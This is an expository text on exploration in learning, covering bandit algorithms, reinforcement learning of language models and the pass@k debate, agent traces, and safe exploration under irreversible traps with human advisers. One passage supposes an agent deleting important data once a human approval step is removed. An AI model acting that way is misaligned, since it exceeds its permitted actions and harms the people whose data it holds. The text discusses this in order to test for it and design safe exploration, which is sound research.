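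In one model, people choose between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts from the same prior beliefs and sees the full history. Each person makes a fixed number of decisions, chooses the best plan for those decisions alone, and can skip a decision without penalty. For every prior in the model, the group has a positive probability of giving up on the better option after a few tries. The group's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of people, provided that making a choice takes little enough effort. This holds whether people care about their total reward, their best result or their worst result.

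A small example shows why the extra decisions don't add up. Everyone knows that option A succeeds 60 percent of the time and considers all success rates for option B equally likely. Each person makes five decisions and wants as many successes as possible from those five. The first person expects 3.00 successes from using only A and 3.09 from trying B first and switching to A if B does poorly, so she tries B. If that try fails, the next person expects only 2.73 successes from the best plan that starts with B, so nobody tries B again. Even if B's true success rate is 80 percent, there is a one in five chance that the first try fails and B is never tried again.

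If each person made only two decisions, even the first would not try B. People are more willing to explore when they have more decisions to make, and Banihashem and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of failure that shrinks exponentially with the number of decisions per person. How quickly the actual probability falls is an open question.

There are exceptions. If rewards are not random, and each person makes two decisions and cares only about the better result, the first person tries both options and everyone knows from then on which option is better. In most cases, though, someone outside the group, such as the platform, has to provide the exploration.

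### Exploration for free

Varied circumstances can provide the missing evidence without deliberate exploration. Suppose a commuter chooses between several bus lines, and each line's walking distance and riding time vary independently from day to day. She dislikes each minute of walking and each minute of riding by a fixed amount, whichever line she takes. Even if she always takes the line that looks best, she experiences many combinations of walking and riding, so she learns both amounts and can use them to judge lines she has never taken.

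Slivkins and colleagues prove that such problems have no decoys if the circumstances of every option vary in enough different directions. Small variations are enough, although learning may take longer. This agrees with earlier results, from 2018 onwards, in which greedy learners did nearly as well as the best possible rules when random noise affected the circumstances.

The commuter's evidence depends on two assumptions. The first is that no option has a unique feature. If one of the lines is a ferry, she can't learn from bus rides how much she enjoys being on the water, and she may never take the ferry. The second is that the same simple formula holds for every option. If she knows only that similar trips are similarly pleasant, she learns little about one line from riding a very different one, and almost all such problems have decoys again. Learning about one option by trying others is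 therefore extrapolation, and it works only as well as the formula that links them.

### Random exploration

A learner can also explore on purpose through *random exploration*, usually called *ε-greedy*, in which it chooses a random option with probability ε and the option with the highest average otherwise. With two options and ε = 10 percent, each option has at least a 5 percent chance of being chosen in every round, whatever the averages are. If the learner's first try of B goes badly, it tries B again after at most 20 rounds on average, and with enough tries its estimate for B gets close to 0.75.

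This rule satisfies positivity in the strict sense, and the probability of each choice is known. An analyst can therefore use the learner's log to evaluate other policies by inverse probability weighting, with a weight of at most 20 for a single decision.

The drawback is that the learner keeps exploring after it has found the best option. At ε = 10 percent, it takes A in 5 percent of rounds even after identifying B as better, which adds about 125 to its regret over 10,000 rounds. A smaller ε reduces this regret but makes the learner slower to discover mistakes. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with the best choice of ε, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). Running 100 times as many rounds therefore leads to about 22 times as much regret, compared with 100 times as much for a greedy learner that can get stuck.

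These small probabilities multiply over a sequence of decisions, as they did on the cyclist's way to the park, so random exploration may only replace a structural violation with a practical one.

### Upper confidence bounds

The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, explores where the learner knows least. Pessimistic offline methods subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, while UCB adds a bonus. In a common version, the score of an option in round t is

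average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has tried it. The learner chooses the option with the highest score.

Suppose the first try of B yields 0. The learner then chooses A in rounds 3 and 4. In round 5, A has three tries and a score of 0.5 + 1.04 = 1.54, while B has one try and a score of 0 + 1.79 = 1.79, so the learner returns to B. The learner eventually retries any neglected option, because ln t keeps growing while that option's n stays the same.

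The rule's guarantee mirrors the one for pessimism. Let R be an option's true average reward and U its upper bound. If â is the chosen option and a* the best one, then

R(a*) ≤ U(a*) ≤ U(â)

as long as the bounds are valid. The loss in that round is therefore at most U(â) − R(â), the amount by which the learner overestimates the option it has just chosen. If the loss is large, the option must have had few tries, and choosing it adds one. Foster and Rakhlin use this argument to show that regret grows roughly as √T, so 100 times as many rounds lead to about ten times as much regret. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no rule can do better in the worst case.

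UCB keeps trying every option over time, but the history determines its choice in each round, so one option has probability 1 and the others have probability 0. Its log therefore does not satisfy the strict condition that inverse probability weighting needs.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. To do this, the learner draws a random value for each unknown reward from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest value.

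Suppose the learner knows that A gives a reward of 0.5 and initially considers all success rates for B equally likely. After one failure, the probability that B's rate exceeds 0.5 is 1/4, so the learner chooses B with probability 1/4 in the next round. After k failures in a row, this probability is (1/2)^(k+1). It becomes small but never reaches zero, and it stays the same while the learner chooses A.

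The protection depends on the prior. If the learner starts out certain that B is worse than A, it will never try B. Foster and Rakhlin prove that with K options and a correct prior, average regret over T rounds is at most √(K · T · ln K), or about 118 for two options and 10,000 rounds. The average is over problems drawn from the prior, so regret on a particular problem can be higher.

All three rules gain information by risking bad rounds, which in a running business can mean lost sales. They also assume that the learner can try again after a bad result.

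### Short horizons

Because exploration has a cost, a rule that explores less can be better when the number of rounds is limited. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study a greedy rule that is slower to give up on an option. It adds imaginary results to the real ones and chooses the option with the highest value of

(total reward + α) / (number of tries + β)

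With α = β = 5, for example, every option starts with five imaginary tries that each paid 1. If the first real try of B pays 0, B's score falls to 5/6, or 0.83. After three tries of A, A's score has fallen to 0.81, below B's, so the learner returns to B. It now abandons B for good only if the zeros ever outnumber the ones by five, which happens with probability (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243.

Zhou and colleagues tested such rules on randomly generated problems with success rates between 1 and 99 percent. The table gives the average regret over 100 problems with two options. The adjusted greedy rule in the table sets α and β from the data and does not require the number of rounds in advance.

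| Rule | 1,200 rounds | 3,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| Random exploration, ε = 10% | 23.4 | 56.1 |
| UCB | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 7.92 |
| Adjusted greedy | 4.16 | 5.54 |

Plain greedy choice did worst, with regret that grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The adjusted rule did better than Thompson sampling. A version of the rule that is given the number of rounds had, on average, 13.5 percent less regret than the strongest established method across 24 settings with two or five options.

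Zhou and colleagues show that as the adjustment becomes stronger, the probability of getting stuck falls exponentially, but the loss from additional early tries rises. For fixed α and β, the probability of getting stuck never reaches zero. With α = β = 5, the loss from permanent mistakes in the original example is about 10 over 10,000 rounds and about 10,000 over ten million rounds.

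## Language models trained and judged on their own samples

A language model has so many possible answers to a question that it will never try most of them, whereas a learner with two options can try each often enough to find out which is better. The model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added.

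After pre-training a model on text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Because the training data come from the model's own attempts, they don't include solutions it never writes.

### Small probabilities and exact zeros

At each step, the model gives every token i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

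pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A language model's softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite text has some chance of appearing, and positivity holds structurally for any target policy. It can still be violated in practice because small probabilities multiply. A solution that needs six steps, each with a probability of 10 percent, appears on average once in a million attempts.

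Sampling rules can make a positivity violation structural. *Top-p sampling* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p and drops the rest. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1 percent. With p = 0.95, the rule keeps the first three, which add up to 96 percent. The other two have a probability of exactly zero, so however many samples are drawn, none will contain a solution that needs one of them at this point.

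A low *temperature* is a milder restriction. At a temperature of 0.6, the program raises each probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescales the results. The least likely of the five tokens goes from 1/70 as likely as the first to about 1/1,200 as likely.

### Why unsampled answers have no effect

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to problem x, and let the reward r(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To increase the average reward, training moves the model's parameters in the direction of the *policy gradient*:

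Σ_y π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction that makes answer y more likely. Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so the training program estimates it from G sampled ones:

(1/G) Σᵢ r(yᵢ) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

This estimate includes only the sampled answers. Even in the full sum over all possible answers, a rare answer contributes little because each answer is weighted by its probability.

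A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show why it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. In place of the reward, each attempt gets an *advantage*

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ and σ are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and that of each failure is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the rewards from this group don't change the model.

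Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one in a million chance of success, and a training run makes 160,000 attempts in 20,000 groups of eight. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^160,000, or about 15 percent. In the other 85 percent of runs, none of the 20,000 groups has any effect.

Some training methods give wrong answers a reward of −1 and do not subtract the group's average. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a group containing only wrong answers then does change the model. Training makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and moves the lost probability to other answers, but the failures do not show which of those is correct.

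### How many successes are enough

One success is usually too little to learn from. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a training run needs. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text puzzles in which a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key normally opens the chest 80 percent of the time. In 5 percent of cases, the key never works, but another tool, such as a hammer, does. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice.

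The training games showed a player switching tools at that point at frequencies ranging from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. The models learned to switch about as often as the players in those games. Reinforcement learning followed, with 102,400 attempts per run. At the highest frequency, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch reliably. At frequencies of one in 232 or lower, none of the 90 runs did. In these runs, the probability of switching fell by a quarter to a half, because training kept rewarding use of the key, which usually works.

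The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. One in ten runs learned to switch when this number was 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80. The total number of attempts predicted much less. Nine in ten runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, but only one in ten runs with groups of 256 did, even though both made the same number of attempts. The larger groups did worse because a second success in the same group adds little.

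With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in the games once in 232 decisions. More data helped, as we would expect with a practical violation. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training method, and the models had at most 85 million parameters.

In most runs, the model learned to switch to the alternative tool for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A model can therefore become more likely to give an answer it never sampled if it generalises from other problems. This extrapolation worked because the nine obstacles followed the same pattern.

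### The dispute over new solutions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' *pass@k* on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

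The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Suppose, for example, that the starting model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 percent and lowers the rate on B to 0.01 percent. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 11 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model has a 2.5 percent chance of solving B.

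A model can also guess a correct answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. They checked 25 of the hardest problems that the starting model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. On a harder competition test, the starting model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model extended the range of problems a model could solve.

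What a model "could already produce" depends on the number of attempts and on how researchers sample. Yue and colleagues note that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even choosing tokens uniformly at random would give a correct solution, so the dispute is about realistic numbers of attempts. They used a temperature of 0.6 and top-p sampling with p = 0.95, so some solutions may have been impossible in their tests even though the model itself gave them a positive probability.

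### Longer training and help with the first success

One reply is that the training runs were too short or explored too little. ProRL, a method that trains for many more steps, reportedly let models solve a wider range of problems, but they eventually stopped improving. *BroRL* (2025) attributes this plateau to insufficient exploration and reports that a stalled 1.5-billion-parameter model started improving again with more attempts per problem. More attempts per problem gave worse results in the puzzle experiments, but those experiments kept the total number of attempts the same.

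*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used partial credit to make the first success easier to reach. The starting model failed every sampled attempt at a family of programming tasks, and training it with a reward only for passing all tests did not work. The researchers then rewarded it for each test passed, which distinguishes better failures from worse ones, and later switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 percent of attempts passed every test. Then the model suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve nearly all the tasks.

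*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a simpler remedy: adding easier versions of a hard task to the training data. This enabled the model to learn the hard task, while several existing methods left its success rate at zero.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) contains evidence for both sides. Another 2,000 steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, and the researchers count part of that increase as a real gain in reasoning. They also examined 29 problems that a model had appeared to solve only after reinforcement learning. But the starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. It had seemed unable to solve them because in the first test it always chose the most likely token, which gives every other answer a probability of zero.

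### Newer results

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the models they started from, using eight attempts per problem in physics and mathematics. Part of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit, and part from being right more often after finishing. The rest is *reach*, which is the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the loss on problems where the trained model did so.

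Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only five of these successes held up. Many of the others were due to luck. In one group of 121, the starting models solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern as Yue and colleagues for a 14-billion-parameter model. The model's success rate rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent with 64 attempts. In a test of 30 problems, that drop would amount to one problem.

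Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that such declines can hide real gains. They followed problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. The researchers attribute these losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. A problem with a success rate of one in eight has a pass@256 of almost 1, so more training on it cannot extend the range of problems the model can solve, but does concentrate probability on a few solutions.

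In their experiment, the model went through the training problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth time, its average success rate on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent with 256 attempts. When Chen and colleagues used negative rewards and trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, the success rate with 256 attempts rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks.

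Cai and colleagues found larger gains by adding solutions from a stronger model. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limits of what a model could solve, trained it on the stronger model's solutions to 20 problems near those limits, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

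The five starting models left problems unsolved in 538 cases, and after the new training they solved 226 of these. Some of these successes may be luck, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77 percent chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models also failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded. But luck can cause losses as well as gains, so it is unlikely to explain the whole average gain.

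Together, the experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve sometimes. It can also teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, if more attempts, partial credit, easier problems or a teacher make a first success likely enough. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results could differ for the largest models.

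### Coverage from pre-training

Pre-training largely determines which solutions are likely enough to reinforce. If the target policy always gives one particular correct answer and the starting model gives it with probability p, the coverage ratio is 1/p, which is also the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce that answer for the first time.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues cite two theoretical results on this connection. In 2025, Dylan Foster and colleagues showed that how often the starting model samples good answers (its coverage) limits how efficiently reinforcement learning can explore. In 2026, Fan Chen and colleagues showed how pre-training on next-token prediction shapes this coverage.

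A model can predict text very well and still have poor coverage. Suppose 1 percent of the solutions in its training text use a certain method, but the model gives that method a probability of only one in a million. This increases its prediction error by about 0.12 bits per solution. For solutions of 500 tokens, that is about 0.0002 bits per token, which would be hard to notice. Yet the model would need a million attempts on average to produce the method, instead of 100.

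### Online and offline preference training

Developers also train language models on human preferences, recorded as pairs of answers marked with the one a person liked better. *Offline* methods train the language model directly on these pairs. *Online* methods use the pairs to train a second model, the *reward model*, which rates new answers that the language model writes during training.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on four datasets. Online training generally gave better results for the same amount of change from the starting model. The online method sees a wider range of answers, but Tang and colleagues found that neither this difference in coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Offline training did improve with data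 that resembled the starting model's own answers. The offline models were better at telling which of two answers people preferred, but worse at writing good ones.

In the Atari experiments with active and passive agents, the active agent received true rewards from the game. In this comparison, the reward model scores new samples only by extrapolating from the same human judgments that the offline method uses, so the samples add no new information about what people want.

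*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under idealised conditions, offline and online training lead to the same result whatever the coverage of the preference data. In a summarisation task with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, however, a judge preferred the offline model's summaries to human ones 49.7 percent of the time and the online model's 56.1 percent of the time. The researchers find one explanation best supported, which is that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. The reward model is then easier to learn, and online training only has to consider policies that do well under such a simple judge.

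A model's own samples can be more informative when a teacher comments on them. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study a learner that imitates an expert. Recordings of the expert contain only situations the expert gets into, so they may not show what to do after the learner's own mistakes. Viano and colleagues prove that some learners relying on value estimates can fail even with unlimited recordings. Their alternative lets the learner act and ask what the expert would do in the situations it reaches. Interaction matters less if the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately.

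### Traces of deployed agents

Companies increasingly use language models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results. An agent can get stuck in the same way as a greedy learner. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, describe one agent in a simulated household that repeated an impossible action until it ran out of steps, and another that went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave. Such steps lengthen the *trace*, the record of the agent's steps, but reveal nothing new. Dupty and colleagues improved performance by penalizing an agent during training whenever it received an observation it had already seen in the same episode.

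Developers often want to know which step caused a success or a failure. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define the effect of replacing action a with action a′ as

E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | h]

where Y is the final result and h is everything up to that step. Confounding is a smaller problem than in hospital records. If the trace contains all the text the model saw, the only other influence on its choice is the random draw of tokens, so each choice is like a small randomised experiment.

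Positivity is the harder condition to meet. If an agent starts every task by reading the same file, its successes and failures all begin with that step, so no number of traces can show whether the step helped. To look for alternatives, He and colleagues restarted agents from the same point eight times, but this can miss alternatives the agent rarely chooses.

Where the agent showed no variation, the researchers replaced its action with another one, ran it, and let the agent continue from the real result. This provides the missing evidence but requires extra runs. They tested 190 steps in 38 tasks that required finding the files relevant to a software problem, which took 1,901 continuations and almost 13 hours. About 5 percent of the effects looked significant, as expected from chance alone, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests. Positivity makes an effect measurable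 in principle, but the effect may still be too small to detect with a practical number of runs.

A language model asked to judge the trace will name a decisive step anyway. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model judged the same traces with and without the steps that came after the one under review. When it could see the later steps, it placed the blame later in 59 of 70 cases, by about half the length of the trace on average. Its answer therefore depended on what happened afterwards, which should play no part in estimating the effect of a step.

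### What a record without failures supports

Suppose an agent has completed a million tasks without a failure. If each task has a probability p of failing, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^1,000,000, which falls below 5 percent when p exceeds about three in a million (ln 20 / 1,000,000). We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

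The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, that future tasks resemble them and that someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, the limit rises to 30 in a million. If the million tasks are 1,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times each, and the agent does nearly the same thing every time, the record is closer to 1,000 independent trials, with a limit of three in a thousand.

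The limit also does not apply to situations that never arose. Suppose 1 percent of next year's tasks will be of a new kind. The agent could fail at all of them without contradicting the record, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 1 percent, more than 3,000 times the original limit. A longer record of the old tasks would not lower this figure.

Safety measures can create such gaps. If an agent has always needed a person's approval to delete files, its record contains no unapproved deletions, so no one can tell from the record whether it would sometimes delete important data without that requirement. A company that plans to remove the approval step therefore has to test the agent without it, for example on a copy of the files.

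## A choice that cannot be undone: when no policy can visit everything

A company that tests an agent on a copy of its files can restore the copy and try something else. Without a copy, one choice can permanently rule out another. A learner willing to take every action may then still be unable to find out where each one leads.

### Two hidden bits

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a minimal example with two hidden bits, and therefore four possible worlds. At the first step, the learner chooses which bit to read. From then on it sees only zeros, whatever it does.

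Suppose the learner reads the first bit with probability s, and an analyst later uses its record to work out one of the bits. Let the error be the probability of a wrong answer in the least favourable world. With the best method of guessing, the errors are

- first bit: (1 − s)/2
- second bit: s/2

With probability s, the record contains the first bit and the analyst gets it right. Otherwise the record looks the same whether the first bit is 0 or 1. If she then answers "1" with probability g, she is wrong with probability g when the bit is 0 and 1 − g when it is 1. The larger of these two error probabilities is at least 1/2, and she can achieve exactly 1/2 by tossing a fair coin.

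A learner that reads the first bit 90 percent of the time has errors of 5 and 45 percent. The two errors always add up to 50 percent, so one of them is at least 25 percent no matter how long the run continues.

If the learner chooses by a coin toss, each first action has probability 1/2, so positivity holds. Ten independent runs in the same world would reveal both bits with probability 99.8 percent. But a single run contains only one first action, and a positive probability of taking the other adds nothing to the run's record. An assumption linking the bits could replace the missing reading. For example, if the analyst knows that the bits are equal, reading either one reveals both.

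In another example from Viteri and colleagues, one of two irreversible options is clearly more informative. A machine's alarm rings once at an unknown time or never. At start-up, the learner permanently chooses either an inspection or a play mode. The inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, which the play mode keeps on. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the learner already knows, so turning it off loses no information about the machine. If both discount later rewards in the same way, a learner rewarded for surprising observations always chooses the play mode, while a learner rewarded for expected information about the machine chooses the inspection.

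### Traps

Irreversible choices can also reduce reward. A *trap* is a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time, however well the learner acts afterwards. In an example from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where all rewards are 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped.

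Suppose the learner doesn't know which environment it is in and chooses action a first with probability q. Over T steps, its expected regret is about (1 − q)T in the first environment and qT in the second, so in at least one of them the regret is about T/2 or more. After one step the learner knows which action was right, but if it chose the other one, it can no longer use this knowledge. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

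The exploration rules that helped the greedy learner with two options are dangerous when a choice cannot be undone. An upper confidence bound favours a fatal action because nobody has tried it. With two actions, one of them fatal, and ε = 10 percent, random exploration gives the learner less than an even chance of surviving 14 steps.

### The finite-diameter condition

Standard guarantees for online learning exclude traps by assumption. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *diameter* of a Markov decision process as

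D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π]

For each pair of states, we take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. The diameter is the longest of these average times. If it is finite, the learner can get from any state to any other, and researchers call the process *communicating*.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of their upper-confidence-bound algorithm over T steps is at most

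34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. They also show that, in long enough runs, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

The diameter matters because one exploratory action can take the learner to a bad part of the environment, from which it may need up to D steps to return. Suppose the only way out of some state works with probability p at each attempt, so leaving takes 1/p steps on average. If p falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the average exit time rises from 100 to 10,000 steps. If this exit time determines the diameter, the bound becomes 100 times as large, and guaranteeing a given average regret takes about 10,000 times as many steps. At p = 0 the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

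*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) describes the finite-diameter condition as fairly standard and notes that it holds exactly when every policy that gives each action a positive probability keeps returning to every state. If the environment has a trap, a policy can satisfy positivity at each decision and still lose access to most of the environment.

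Two papers relax the condition slightly. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) also allows states that the learner eventually leaves for good under every policy. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) handles states that the learner can never reach. Standard optimistic algorithms assign high rewards to such states and keep trying to reach them. Neither relaxation covers a state that the learner can enter by mistake and then cannot leave.

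### Why exploring forever is fatal

A learner could explore less and less, so that a fatal step becomes ever less likely. Suppose it tries an unknown action at step t with probability 1/t, starting at step 2. If the action is fatal, the learner survives the first n steps with probability

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/n) = 1/n

which is 0.1 percent for n = 1,000. If the action is harmless, the learner tries it only about 6.5 times on average in those 1,000 steps. With probabilities of 1/t² instead, it has a 50 percent chance of surviving forever, but it would try a harmless action only 0.64 times on average in an infinite run. When the tries are independent, the learner tries a harmless action infinitely often only if the probabilities add up to infinity. In that case, its chance of surviving a fatal one is zero.

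Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general version for agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every environment with computable probabilities. The expected future reward of such an agent gets arbitrarily close to the best it could achieve from its current position. This condition is weaker than low regret, because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if it does as well as possible there.

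The proof also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. It has two steps:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only n times, although suitable situations keep recurring. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the next try, which would bring maximal rewards forever. The agent never makes that try, so its observations have the same probabilities in both environments. But in the second environment it stays below the optimum forever, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore try every plan infinitely often.
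2. Suppose a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. The chance of surviving n tries is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 percent, it falls below 0.7 percent after 500 tries, and it approaches zero as the tries continue.

The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed, unless it permanently runs out of recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world would normally have them. The first step uses the same idea as the proof about the treatment nobody received.

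### How far the result reaches

The theorem gives no time limit, so an agent might do useful work for a very long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated. "Incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as an agent that has made its surroundings permanently safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that destruction could become inaccessible for reasons other than a real loss of ability.

The most important restriction is the demand for optimality in every computable environment, including those where the rules suddenly change after a thousand identical results. A reader of Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that we know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic uncertainties still force a choice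 between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection limits where the theorem applies in practice, but it relies on knowledge that the agent did not get from its own exploration.

An agent that maximizes expected reward under its prior beliefs can avoid this outcome by ceasing to explore. In an example from the paper, one button always pays 0.5, and another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second button never paying, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second button at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the button never pays is 102/103. Another try would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. If the button starts to pay at step 200, the agent never finds out. The theorem therefore allows safe agents, but they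 are not guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in every environment.

### Prior knowledge

Kosoy's example is easy if the learner knows from the start that action b is a trap. Plaut and colleagues describe research in which the learner knows which actions are catastrophic, or starts with a policy known to be safe. This knowledge has to come from outside the learner's own experience, such as from physics or other people's accidents, and the learner can fail if even one trap is missing from it.

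If only the probabilities of various traps are known, finding even an approximately best policy is NP-hard, according to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), so nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even when there are only a few possible environments and nothing in them is random.

### An adviser who knows the traps

In Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning*, the learner can hand any decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. In every state, the adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take a best long-term action with at least some small probability. The adviser doesn't have to be skilled, and one who chooses at random qualifies if there are no traps.

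The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It regularly draws one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it; otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

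The upper bound on total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows roughly as the 1/4 power. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the learner makes about ten times as many delegations in total.

The learner never finds out what a trap contains and relies instead on the adviser's choices. The second condition on the adviser is a positivity condition, which requires the adviser to have a positive probability of taking the actions that a best policy would take. If the adviser avoids an excellent action out of habit, the guarantee no longer applies.

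Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, for general environments. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Its probability of deferring falls to zero, and its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and deferred in about 7 percent of steps. Its exploration is safe by design, but it could still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

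Both Kosoy's learner and Mentee need a trustworthy adviser. Kosoy's learner also needs a finite number of states, so that it can return to the same state. Plaut and colleagues remove this requirement by assuming that what the mentor does in one state is a good guide to similar states. Their learner asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Its average regret relative to the mentor and its rate of requests both fall to zero.

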